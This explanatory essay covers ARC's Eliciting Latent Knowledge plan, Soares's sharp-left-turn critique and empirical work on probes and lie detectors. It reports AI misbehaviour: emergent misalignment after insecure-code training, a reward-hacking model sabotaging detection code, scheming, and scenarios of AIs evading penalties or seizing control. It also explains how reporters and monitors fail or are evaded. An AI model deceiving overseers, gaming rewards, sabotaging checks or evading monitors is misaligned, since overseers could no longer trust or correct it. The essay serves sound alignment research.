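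Progress sped up once, in 2024, but capabilities didn't jump. Epoch AI puts progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though it warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, and growth in that length sped up by 40% in October 2024. When Epoch AI fitted different curves to four measures of progress, three showed strong evidence of acceleration. For those three, the curve that best predicted held-out data was a straight line followed by a steeper one.

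The pace may have changed again. According to Globaia, a secondary source, a METR assessment dated November 5, 2026 estimates that progress at Anthropic has about doubled. METR cautions that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

Scores on a single test can rise much more abruptly than an average over many tests, which stays fairly smooth when one score jumps. Better software around a model can also raise its score without changing the model, which would be a small example of the overhang that Krakovna and colleagues describe. But a jump on only one test is, if anything, evidence against the claim that abilities in every field broaden at once.

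A smooth index is also weaker evidence against a sudden jump than it looks. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the Epoch index to IQ. The step from 115 to 130 is not really the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, and the distance between points depends on the model's assumptions. A straight line on such a scale can't rule out a sudden change in what an AI can do in the world. Abilities can also rise steadily past a point where their consequences change abruptly. So Epoch's data make an overnight leap look less likely, but they provide almost no evidence about whether alignment would keep up.

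### How misbehavior spreads

Experiments on trained models address that question more directly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues briefly trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 further coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised the idea of AIs enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

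The researchers then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model trained on it didn't become broadly misaligned. It seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code, and why.

In November 2025, Anthropic found a similar effect in more ordinary training. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that it could pass by cheating. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, earns a high score without doing the job. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to cheating. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

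Ordinary safety training fixed the model's behavior in chat, but much of the misbehavior remained when it worked on tasks as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

Both experiments show that a model's behavior in training doesn't determine how it will behave elsewhere. Two models can produce the same bad code, or cheat equally often, and generalize in opposite ways. This supports Soares's worry about judging an AI by its behavior. It also gives ARC some support, because a difference between two models that behave alike in training must be in their weights, where explaining the network might reveal it.

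Neither experiment tests the sharp left turn, though, because Soares's prediction is about what happens when a model's level of ability changes. The extra training changed how the models behaved without making them much more capable, so the results cover only new situations at about the same level of ability.

### How good behavior spreads

Developers have tried to use the same effect to their advantage. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents discussing their Model Spec, a text that sets out how a model should behave. They did this after the models' general training on text and before the training meant to align them. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced misbehavior by models acting as agents.

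OpenAI's results with a related method were more mixed. Models are trained on a great deal of online discussion about AIs turning against people, and some researchers suspect that this teaches them to behave that way. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) examines whether adding documents about AI behavior in the middle of training has effects that carry over to agents. The documents helped in chat, especially early in the reinforcement learning that followed, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and on some agent tests that closely resembled the documents. But they did not broadly improve results on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers.

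Documents about misaligned AIs helped about as much as documents about aligned ones in most settings. This suggests that the documents mainly made the topic more prominent to the model and did less to give it good values. A better test score may therefore not mean that the model has better aims.

Rewarding good behavior directly seems to generalize more broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model on realistic situations that called for beneficial traits. The model improved on dozens of tests of aligned and beneficial behavior, including tests in fields outside its training. The Decoder, a news site, reports that a model trained without health or science examples still did better on health tests. Hostile prompts that badly destabilized the original model had much less effect on the new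 one, and harmful retraining weakened its good traits less.

This is probably the best evidence here against the idea that good behavior learned in training is always shallow. But it comes from OpenAI researchers testing their own method, and they applied the pressure from outside, through prompts and retraining. Soares expects the pressure to come from the AI itself, once it reasons well enough to see what it gives up by behaving well, and a model can resist a hostile user without ever having faced that kind of pressure.

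### Christiano's route without a turn

Christiano thinks disaster doesn't require a sharp turn. In *Returning to ARC*, he imagines developers penalizing an AI whenever they catch it cheating for reward. The AI may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to avoid getting caught. In the second case, if it becomes powerful enough, the surest way to avoid a penalty is to stop people from regaining control. He thinks nothing "conceptually surprising" has to change between a model that hacks into Hugging Face for reward and a smarter one that tries to take over the US government, because the behavior is similar.

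The AI in this story wants the same thing throughout. It stops behaving well because the penalties no longer work on it. This explanation doesn't depend on the evolution analogy, or assume that the AI's abilities jump, broaden all at once, or come from outside training.

Alignment could fail suddenly even if capabilities improve steadily. Christiano says that even people who are optimistic about monitoring AIs typically expect it to break down eventually, when people can't recognize malicious behavior even after someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will be. He thinks the breakdowns of different methods are highly correlated, so they could all fail at around the same time. That would look a lot like Soares's prediction that alignment fails all at once.

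Christiano also describes something close to Soares's free parameter. Suppose an AI drifts into an ambitious long-term goal. It would want developers to deploy it widely, so it would do whatever made it look aligned in their tests. Training would reward this, and more training might make the AI smarter without correcting the goal.

He says a method "breaks down" when developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. He doesn't think today's systems have reached that point, and he believes developers could push existing methods much harder. One commenter thinks most of those methods amount to ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks vaguely associated with good behavior, and that the recent security incidents happened at roughly similar rates across companies that had invested very differently in alignment. This is an impression rather than a measurement,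 but if it is correct, there is little working alignment for a jump in capabilities to break.

How much this matters to ARC depends on where the new abilities come from. Pope expects most alignment methods to survive advances in capability. He lists eight methods and eleven advances and predicts that none of the advances will conflict catastrophically with any of the methods, though he urges people to test this. One of the eight is a technique for finding a language model's latent knowledge. But Pope makes an exception for methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure, because a new architecture may need new tools. ARC's methods do depend on internal structure, but ARC hopes to avoid the problem by having software find new explanations for each network.

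Christiano contrasts ARC's plan for a better loss function with the more usual approach. In that approach, developers train an AI on familiar situations and adjust the architecture, the order of the training material and so on until it happens to generalize well. This fails if every sufficiently capable model games its training regardless of such adjustments. He thinks ARC's methods would probably work even then.

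## How a latent-knowledge reporter is trained and how its answers could guide training

ARC wanted a better loss function from the start. In its 2021 plan for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), people would use a reporter's answers to help score an AI's plans. This works only if the answers are true. Christiano and colleagues try several ways to guarantee that they are, and find a possible failure in each.

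### Fitting the reporter to human labels

The vault's predictor first computes a latent state, a list of numbers representing what is going on in the building, and then produces the later video from it. In the version Christiano and colleagues describe, engineers train the predictor on records that each contain the video before the vault acted, the vault's actions, and the video afterwards. The predictor guesses the latent state twice, once without the later video and once with it. The loss is higher when the two guesses differ, and when the first guess leads to the wrong video.

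Engineers then train the reporter:

1. People take a record and ask a question that they are sure they can answer, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. A weak AI ran the vault in these records, so any tampering is obvious.
2. The reporter receives the question and the latent state, and outputs an answer.
3. People score the answer. A good answer gets a loss of zero, and a bad one gets more.
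4. Gradient descent adjusts the reporter's parameters to lower the average loss.

People never look at the latent state, so their scores can't directly reward the reporter for reading it correctly. A direct translator finds the entries that represent the diamond and puts them into human terms. A human simulator extracts only the actions and the video, then works out what a person watching would conclude. In an invented training set of 1,000 cases, the two might compare like this:

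| What happened | Training cases | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | 700 | there | there | there |
| A thief took it in plain view | 250 | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief took it and taped up a crooked photo | 50 | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief took it and faked the picture perfectly | 0 | would be "there" | gone | there |

Both reporters answer all 1,000 training cases correctly, so both have zero loss. They disagree only in cases where the camera misleads people, and the training set has none, so the loss doesn't push gradient descent toward one over the other.

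Labeling mistakes make this problem worse. Suppose people label two perfect fakes in the training set "there". The human simulator copies the mistakes and keeps its loss of zero. The direct translator answers "gone" both times, so if each answer that disagrees with its label has a loss of 1, its average loss is 0.002. Training now favors the human simulator because it makes the same mistakes as the people who labeled the data.

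Christiano and colleagues think developers could manage labeling errors by penalizing an answer only when people are confident that another is clearly better, and by rechecking or discarding the few cases that most influence the reporter. If 10,000 examples are enough to train a direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. The tie worries them more because it remains even when every label is right.

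### Better data

ARC tests ideas on paper, in a game between a "builder" who proposes a training method and a "breaker" who describes a case where that method would fail. The case must be plausible and free of contradictions, but it doesn't have to be likely.

In most of these cases, the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows showing which ones depend on which. The two nets contain different variables. Real neural networks are messier, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the mess would make honest answers easier to get. It would also be strange to trust a method on a complicated predictor if it fails on a simple one.

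The builder would naturally start by including some deceptive cases in the training set. A trusted person could run the vault, try to fool colleagues who are watching, and then supply the correct labels. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one while the observers happen to check three others. A reporter that simulates the observers gets this case wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

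The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a far more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels whenever the direct translator does, but it would still miss an attack that relied on an unknown fact about transistors.

Other AIs could teach the operator more science, which would in principle make such attacks rarer. But gradient descent may pick up some knowledge with much less compute than any process that people can follow. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than one that only predicts the fold. The training set would then cover only what people and their assistants understand, and the predictor's knowledge could go beyond that.

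### Penalizing the wrong kind of reporter

If the two reporters give the same answers in training, developers might still be able to tell them apart by how they are built or how much work they do. They would add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. With perfect labels, both reporters have the same loss on the answers, so training should favor the one with the lower penalty.

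One candidate is a penalty on complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, whereas a direct translator only needs a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. The penalty favors the translator only while the dictionary is smaller than the human model, and the dictionary may keep growing with the predictor while the human model stays the same size. In an invented example, the simulator needs 50 million parameters for any predictor, while the translator needs 5 million for a small predictor and 500 million for a huge one. The penalty would then favor the translator for the small predictor and the simulator for the huge one.

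Christiano and colleagues work this out in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three rules. The people in their example see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or collide. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its size grows in proportion to the pattern. The rules people use to predict how objects behave grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, simulating the people can take fewer parameters than a direct translator.

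A penalty on computation time favors the translator for a different reason. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while a simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion each time. The counterexample is again a very large predictor. If it has 10 trillion variables, even looking up an answer may mean combining a great many of them. Simulating a person may take less computation, because training uses only scenes that people can judge with confidence. Training on harder puzzles doesn't obviously help. Simulating a person cracking an encrypted message would take too much computation, but the predictor couldn't crack it either, so the translator would have no advantage.

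The report treats this counterexample as much less discouraging than the others, because it does not rule out a cleverly chosen training set on which translation takes less computation.

Another proposal is to penalize a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation. If the predictor works through events in order, a translator can answer "gone" once the predictor reaches the theft, but a simulator must wait to find out whether the video will reveal it. The breaker imagines a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond later. The fastest reporter could then answer "safe" as soon as it was clear either that the diamond was safe or that people would believe it was, before the predictor had reached the theft.

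### Checking answers against each other

A human simulator treats each case separately, so its mistakes might form a pattern across many cases. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. In some cases, the vault also keeps accessing one location in a computer's memory, which can corrupt the neighboring memory and eventually the camera feed. The predictor represents this mechanism and gives tampering a 49% chance in these cases. People can see the memory access but don't know that it matters, so they still put the chance at 1%.

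The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of these cases. A direct translator reports tampering in 49% of all the cases and a successful defense in 1%. A human simulator bases its answers on the picture of a safe diamond, which people would consider equally likely to come from a defense or from tampering, so it attributes about 25% of all the cases to each.

It also almost never reports both, since either is enough to explain the picture. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together about 6% of the time, but they do so in less than 1% of the simulator's answers. The direct translator's answers show no such link. A person who compared many answers might notice that the two explanations occur together less often than chance would predict, and training could penalize the pattern.

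A reporter could get around this check too, by simulating a person and then adjusting its answers until the suspicious pattern disappeared. To do that, it would need to find where people's predictions go wrong. A model only twice the size of the human one might find those errors, even if the predictor were a trillion times larger, so the reporter might not need to run the predictor many times. Faking consistency could then take less computation than translating the predictor's knowledge. The report calls this argument "very far from watertight", and some consistency check may still give honest answers a large advantage.

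A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* would reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator depends only on what the camera shows and so gives the same answer for many different latent states. But a reporter could use the latent state as a random seed to pick among answers. If a person watching the video would be 90% sure that the diamond is real, the reporter could answer "real" for 90% of latent states and "fake" for the rest. Its answers would vary without depending on whether the diamond was there.

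These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would. Training might find a direct translator in practice even if no penalty guarantees it. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were no longer sure that ELK posed any fundamental difficulty, rather than many technical problems with particular methods. They didn't all agree on the odds, but Christiano put the chance that ELK has a solution that works in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

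### How the answers would steer

ARC always intended to use the reporter's answers, which could guide the AI's training. As Soares says, a reporter that only answered questions would leave the AI's behavior unchanged.

If the vault's owner scores plans by the video alone, a plan that fakes the video perfectly might get ten out of ten, while a real defense that wrecks the door gets eight. Once the score takes into account the reporter's answer that the diamond is gone, the fake's score drops to zero and the search picks the real defense.

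Developers could also train an AI to propose good plans itself. *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, an online exchange about the proposal, explains that ARC hopes to use the loss "How much do we like the actions proposed by this system?" If overseers knew everything the AI knew, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training rewards the outputs that people prefer. ELK is for cases where the overseers lack information that would change their minds. Once ELK gives them that information, they score the actions differently, which changes the loss and therefore how gradient descent updates the AI.

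This answers a simple version of the complaint, because true reports would affect what an AI learns to do. But its developers would still rely on training to produce an AI that wants what the scores reward.

### Asking only narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues want "narrow" elicitation, in which the reporter answers questions that already make sense to people and that have clear answers for anyone who knows what happened. People couldn't simply ask the reporter how good a plan is, because it would need a theory of what people value, including how they should value things they have never thought about.

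The question they care about most is why people look safe on camera. The ordinary explanation is that the AI kept them safe and the camera recorded it. But the camera could be pointing at a video, the people could be actors, or tiny computers could be controlling the people's neurons. The reporter only has to reject the ordinary explanation. It doesn't have to describe these alternatives, and it may offer no better explanation than chance.

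In one example, Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and a tiny machine in his brain makes him pick 7. The reporter can say the choice was random, because people already think of such choices that way. If Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine makes Bob say "Paris", the reporter must not say that he learned it at school, because people have that specific explanation in mind and it is false in this case.

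Soares's strawberry test, which requires an AI to build a new strawberry, shows how this approach limits what a developer could aim for. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a reporter to settle whether an object that an AI assembled from scratch counts as a strawberry. They would instead ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, and people can follow this history back to before the AI did anything strange. If they trace the history of an assembled strawberry, they soon reach a step they can't explain. A developer could therefore use narrow questions to pick out plans that give people an ordinary strawberry, but not to confirm that an AI had built a new one. This limit matters less if the developer mainly wants to keep people safe.

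### Leaving the larger judgments to later

An overseer can know that people will be safe tomorrow without knowing whether a plan will turn out well in fifty years. The proposed solution is a chain of delegation. A person looks at possible versions of himself a day from now and chooses which one he would trust to make later decisions. The choice can depend on plain facts, such as whether that future self has eaten or been shot. The chosen version then picks someone to trust on the following day, and so on. The AI's task is to take the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

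The AI wouldn't have to predict that person's philosophy. In most cases, it would only need to keep people safe and gather resources for them to use once they have decided what they want. In the exchange *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, ARC's side says that an AI should not replace people's own moral deliberation, and that people should decide when AI takes part in it.

But narrow questions can miss slow manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips and chooses a ten-second advertisement for one viewer. Five years later, the viewer decides to spend his life making paperclips. Each day in between seemed normal to him, so he would have approved every step.

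Suppose an advertisement persuades a man to want a world devoted to paperclips. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes comparing him with the many versions of himself who saw other advertisements. Nearly all of them would consider that world bad, so the AI should distrust the one who doesn't. But unusual results aren't always bad. If most mixtures of gases slowly drove people mad and only normal air kept them sane, the comparison would lead the AI to distrust the sane people. The AI would therefore also need to prefer conditions like those people have always lived in. It would also have to answer questions about events that never happened, and the paper says it is unclear whether we can ask an AI to do this.

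So the narrowness moves some of the difficulty from the reporter to the procedure that uses its answers. One participant in the online exchange made a similar point about getting good human feedback. The rest of the method can be simpler if ELK achieves more.

### What the reply to Soares concedes

Mark Xu, one of the ELK report's three authors, answered Soares in a comment under the 2022 essay. He first objected to the idea that developers would use ELK to ask an AI whether it was being deceptive, because the AI might not know. Xu wrote that ARC was comfortable with not understanding much of what an AI was "thinking", as long as ARC could get answers to a set of narrow questions and use them to tell how good an action's consequences were.

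He also said that ELK wasn't intended to address the sharp left turn. He described it as an ingredient in a solution to outer alignment, and put Soares's problem roughly under inner alignment. Outer alignment means finding a training objective that people would be happy for an AI to pursue fully. Inner alignment means ensuring that training produces an AI that pursues that objective, rather than one that does well in training for reasons of its own.

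This is a large concession, because ELK could work perfectly and still leave unsolved the problem that Soares considers central. Christiano and colleagues had already made a similar concession, that the AI trained on the improved scores might behave well in training and seek power after deployment. They also list topics ELK doesn't address, including the incentives of powerful optimizers and the meaning of "agency" and "corrigibility".

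But Xu, in reply, doesn't accept that outer alignment is a side issue. The ELK report illustrates the problem with Cakey, an imaginary AI whose training rewards it for baking delicious cakes. Once Cakey is clever enough, it overthrows the government and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks forever. Like Christiano's later story of an AI that learns to avoid getting caught, this story doesn't depend on a sharp left turn.

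To replace Cakey, Christiano and colleagues would first search for instructions that let people, with AI help, bake equally good cakes. These instructions might include a model of the world that nobody understands, and ELK would translate it. People could then use the model's predictions to score possible futures by whether humans are safe and still able to choose for themselves. They would train a new AI on these scores. Christiano and colleagues believe that translating the model is much of what makes the plan difficult.

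They also had more hope for inner alignment than Xu's comment suggests. A deceptive AI and a well-meaning one can have the same loss in training, just as a human simulator and a direct translator can, so they expected the same techniques to apply to both pairs. The comparison is reasonable but of limited use, because the penalties they tried depend on particular differences between the two reporters, such as the human simulator having to simulate a person's reasoning. A deceptive AI may not differ from an honest one in those ways.

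### A reporter that people optimize against

If an AI's score depends on a reporter's answers, the AI could raise its score by exploiting the reporter's mistakes. *The ELK Framing I've Used* describes this problem for a separate component that turns sensor data into a written description of the world. The planning AI could arrange for the sensors to receive data that leads to a favorable description, whatever was really happening.

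Suppose a reporter catches 9,999 of every 10,000 bad plans, which would be an excellent result in an ordinary test. If a search goes through a million bad plans, about 100 will get past it. These figures are invented, but the problem is general. A faked defense avoids the damaged doors and other drawbacks of a real one, so some of the 100 may score higher than any honest plan, and the search will then choose one of them. Training an AI on the scores can have the same effect more slowly, because it rewards the kinds of plans the reporter misjudges.

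A rare failure matters a great deal if a powerful search is likely to find it, which helps explain why ARC tests ideas so harshly. For this approach to work, people would have to ask questions that cover every kind of harm they care about, and the reporter would have to answer them correctly even for plans selected because its answers made them look good. It would also have to stay accurate as the AI learning from those answers changes.

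## Whether a reporter stays accurate when the model's abilities jump

ARC's plan needs a reporter that keeps giving true answers while the AI it reads is changing. Soares thinks the reporter would fail during the sharp left turn, when people would need it most.

### Why Soares expects the reporter to fail

In Soares's invented dialogue, Imaginary Ryan proposes three systems: the AI itself, a reporter that would tell developers the moment the AI began to contemplate deception, and an adversary that uses the reporter's answers to bring out the bad behavior during training so that gradient descent can correct it. Soares calls the reporter the "ELK head." Imaginary Ryan assumes that if gradient descent can create an intelligence, it can also decode it.

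Soares sets aside whether this is practical. He supposes that the AI takes the sharp left turn with all three systems in place, and that faults in its goals that made no difference before now start to matter. Developers have to remove them, and he sees three obstacles:

1. The new abilities may not have come from gradient descent, so showing the bad behavior to gradient descent may not fix it, or not quickly.
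2. The AI's new concepts may be unreadable to the reporter. Soares imagines someone scanning the brains of mammals all through their evolution. The scanner has decoded how the animals see and found their hunger instincts, and the work goes well up to the primates. Then one primate invents language and abstract mathematics, and tools made for reading vision are little help with thoughts about topology.
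3. If the reporter does keep up, it can decode an alien mind. Soares thinks this takes a great deal of ability, quite possibly of a kind that people will first get from AIs that have already been through the turn. The reporter would then go through the turn as well, and developers would have to keep it accurate and correctable on the way. This is the same problem he found in the proposal for truthful AI.

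The last two points suggest that ARC must choose between a reporter too simple to understand the AI and one so capable that people have to align it too. But ARC faces this choice only if interpreting an AI takes about as much ability as the AI itself has. ARC's reporter might need much less, because it reuses what the predictor has already computed.

### One training step at a time

Christiano replied in a July 2022 comment under the essay that ARC wants to keep the reporter up to date as gradient descent changes the model. He said he usually thinks about a single training step, and how developers who have a good reporter before the step could find a good one after it. If they can always do this, the reporter stays good to the end of training, however much the model changes.

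The argument also depends on starting with a good reporter, which should be easier to get early on, when the model is weak and people can check most of its knowledge. For instance, the complexity penalty favors a direct translator while the predictor is small.

Christiano thought Soares's point about unreadable concepts meant either that ELK might have no solution or, as Soares had already said, that abilities might come from outside gradient descent. If gradient descent builds a new concept over thousands of steps, developers have thousands of chances to adjust the reporter. They would face an entirely new set of concepts at once only if the model had built it between steps.

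Christiano also rejected the idea of the reporter as a second AI that studies the first and tries to decode it. He asked what kind of thinking by the model would require a highly intelligent reporter. His approach is to take a particular computation, ask why its results stay accurate in unfamiliar situations, and then ask whether the reporter's answers would stay accurate too. One of his cases is a model that reasons from true premises in longer and longer chains. If the model represents the conclusion of a thousand-step argument in the same way as that of a ten-step one, a reporter that can read the ten-step conclusion can probably also read the longer argument's conclusion. Christiano had found no fatal obstacle in the cases he tried, though he and Soares disagree about how much it counts that a method survives every case anyone can describe.

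The reply makes the task more manageable, because developers never have to interpret a finished model that works in unfamiliar ways from scratch. But ARC would still have to show that each step can be done, and it had no method that reliably found a direct translator even for a fixed model.

### Four other sources of ability

Christiano agreed that ability might come from somewhere other than the training steps, and he described four ways it could happen.

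A model might search internally, for example by trying many hypotheses and keeping the ones that fit the data. Christiano thinks aligning such a search is a lot like aligning gradient descent, except that developers can't access the search directly and have to use gradient descent to teach the model to align it. For this to work, training must reward the model for aligning its search, and an aligned search must be nearly as easy to learn as a misaligned one. He tentatively thought that ARC's approaches would provide this reward if they worked at all, but he couldn't say much about ease of learning until the whole method was clearer.

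Patterns of thought inside a model might also compete, and those that are good at gaining influence might come to control what the model does. Developers would have less control over this kind of natural selection than over a search. Christiano thinks a large enough network could be dangerous even before training, because some patterns of activity could beat others during a single pass through it. The solution for internal search might work here too. If not, developers could have the model run a deliberate search more powerful than the accidental selection. He considered the problem tough but not obviously impossible, and gave it low priority because it was so far from existing systems.

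A model might reason about how to think, choosing its next thoughts by what it expects them to achieve. Christiano argues that if developers have kept such a model aligned so far, it will itself try to think in ways that keep it aligned. Reversing the evolution analogy, he says that if people had really cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have tried to build a culture that served that goal.

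Finally, a model might use new algorithms that bring their own alignment problems. A model trying to stay aligned could still fail, much as people who want humanity to flourish may build AIs whose goal is to make paperclips. Christiano considers this a real problem, but he expects an aligned model would be working on it too. He thinks researchers should look for specific algorithms that might cause it.

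Christiano describes what a solution would have to do for search and selection. For the other two, he assumes the model is already aligned when it starts to improve itself. Soares doubts this because he expects some faults in an AI's goals to matter only once it is very capable. A model that reasons carefully about its own thinking could preserve a bad goal as well as a good one. A well-meaning model could also change how it thinks so much that the reporter is no longer accurate, leaving people with only the model's good intentions to rely on.

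### Many small changes or one large one

How accurate a reporter stays depends heavily on when the model changes. Suppose, for illustration, that each training step makes the reporter wrong about 0.01% of the questions it was still getting right, and that training takes 10,000 steps. If nobody updates the reporter, by the end it still correctly answers 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, of the questions it got right at the start.

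Now suppose engineers retrain the reporter after every step and fix half of its current mistakes. Its error rate settles where the new mistakes balance the repairs:

error = (error + 0.01%) / 2, so error = 0.01%

The model has changed just as much, but the reporter is wrong about only one question in 10,000.

In the last case, the model changes by the same amount, but between two training steps, by building up notes while people use it. Nobody retrains the reporter, because no training step happens during the change.

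| How the model changes | When engineers retrain the reporter | Share of questions it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 training steps | never | 63% |
| 10,000 training steps | after every step | 0.01% |
| One equally large gain between steps | only afterwards | 63%, falling to 0.01% after 13 rounds |

The figure of 13 rounds depends on retraining still fixing half of the mistakes each time, which is optimistic when the reporter starts out mostly wrong. The AI may also have acted on a bad plan before the first round.

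The case that favors Christiano has a weakness too, because engineers can fix only the mistakes they can recognize. If one new mistake in ten is about something people can't judge, those mistakes accumulate, and after 10,000 steps the reporter is wrong about nearly 10% of questions, the ones people most need it to answer.

A commenter gave Christiano an example of a model that gains abilities by keeping notes. A language model with frozen weights records and tests hypotheses and designs better prompts for itself, so a reporter whose weights are also frozen might not keep up with it. The commenter compared the model to an immortal scientist with a poor memory who is trapped in an escape room and keeps notes, perhaps in code. Christiano had allowed for such cases when he said that a reporter might need to follow mechanisms other than gradient descent. Developers could try updating the reporter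 while the model is in use, but they would need to notice the change in the model and know some of the right answers.

### Questions harder than the training set

Nobody can test a reporter on an AI that is going through a sharp left turn. Researchers have tested simpler cases, mostly with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and outputs a score for a property such as whether a statement is true. The usual measure of how well a probe works is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

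Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on 12 sets of questions to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a consistent kind of mistake when it mentioned Bob. For example, when the prompt mentioned Bob, the models learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

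They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the model was giving wrong answers. The best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's mistakes and 0.87 for one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts. It therefore recovered about 75% of the difference between the other two scores, and 89% when the questions were no harder than the ones it had trained on. Recovery also improved with more capable base models.

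These results are encouraging for ARC, but the setup contains the same kind of tie as the one between a direct translator and a human simulator. In Alice's prompts, the true answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either. Probes on the middle layers of the network usually followed the truth when they reached Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob. Mallen and colleagues could see which had happened because they knew the answers. (They also tried anomaly detection on these models, and later work by EleutherAI found that it succeeded on some sets of questions and not on others.)

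Truth may also be less prominent to a model than something else in the prompt. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model math problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a distraction to one of the two at random. In some prompts a character agreed with that solution, and in others it had extra punctuation or was in a different tense. One method trained a probe on very easy statements about which of two numbers was larger, in the hope that it would carry over to harder problems. Other methods used no labels and relied, for instance, on finding answers that were consistent with each other.

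Performance fell, especially with the most prominent distractions. On political statements, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true. Canavan and colleagues also tested training sets made up almost entirely of one kind of example, and questions with no definite answer. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The character is the most worrying distraction for ARC, because a probe that tracks what someone in the prompt believes is a crude human simulator.

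A probe can fail on a different kind of question even when the questions are no harder. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes trained on one task failed on others, and sparse probes for different tasks used almost entirely different activations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more mixed results for a 70-billion-parameter model. Probes for five kinds of truth worked well on one another's questions, but a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on them, which means it tended to rank falsehoods above truths. A probe trained on every kind did well on all of them.

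In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), lie detectors with full access to a model averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. More training data sometimes made the new kinds harder to catch. Developers can prepare for this if they know which kinds of lie to expect, but they probably wouldn't know after a jump in the model's abilities.

### After an update, and during a conversation

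Christiano's step-by-step argument is easier to test, because developers update their models all the time. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes, and ran them on updated versions of the models. Some updates were only quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and others were fine-tuning. Across 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update and layer, with several versions of each probe, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1–3% of cases after quantization and in 43–54% after fine-tuning.

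New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there and the old probe was reading it in the wrong place. Duan also repaired old probes without new labels by aligning the new activations with the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

This experiment is the closest one here to what Christiano describes, and it supports his view. A frozen reporter goes out of date quickly, but engineers may be able to fix it with little effort after each update. However, Duan's probes looked for harmful requests, private information, high stakes and refusals, not truth. The fine-tuning also taught the models behaviors such as refusing requests, which is very different from a jump in ability.

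*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss, of roughly 0.08 to 0.10, after fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model. Probes that read activations relative to a common set of anchors lost much less. A local version of the method also helped on that model but worsened results on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Models change far more while they are first learning from text. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a model will get a task right. One type, trained at step 200,000, still scored about 0.75 on the finished model. Another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56. It is impressive that any probe still scored 0.75 after the model had learned so much more, but that is too low to rely on. These probes also predict mistakes, which is different from detecting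 lies.

Later training can also make probes and other monitors less reliable. In the same 70-billion-parameter study, probes transferred between flattering lies and other falsehoods much better before a model's chat training than after it, apparently because the training had separated the two inside the network. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning weakened deception probes from other domains, though probes still worked in the domain they came from. It also cites a finding that some monitors become highly vulnerable once training rewards a model for evading them. ARC would have to watch for such evasion because it wants to use a reporter's answers in training.

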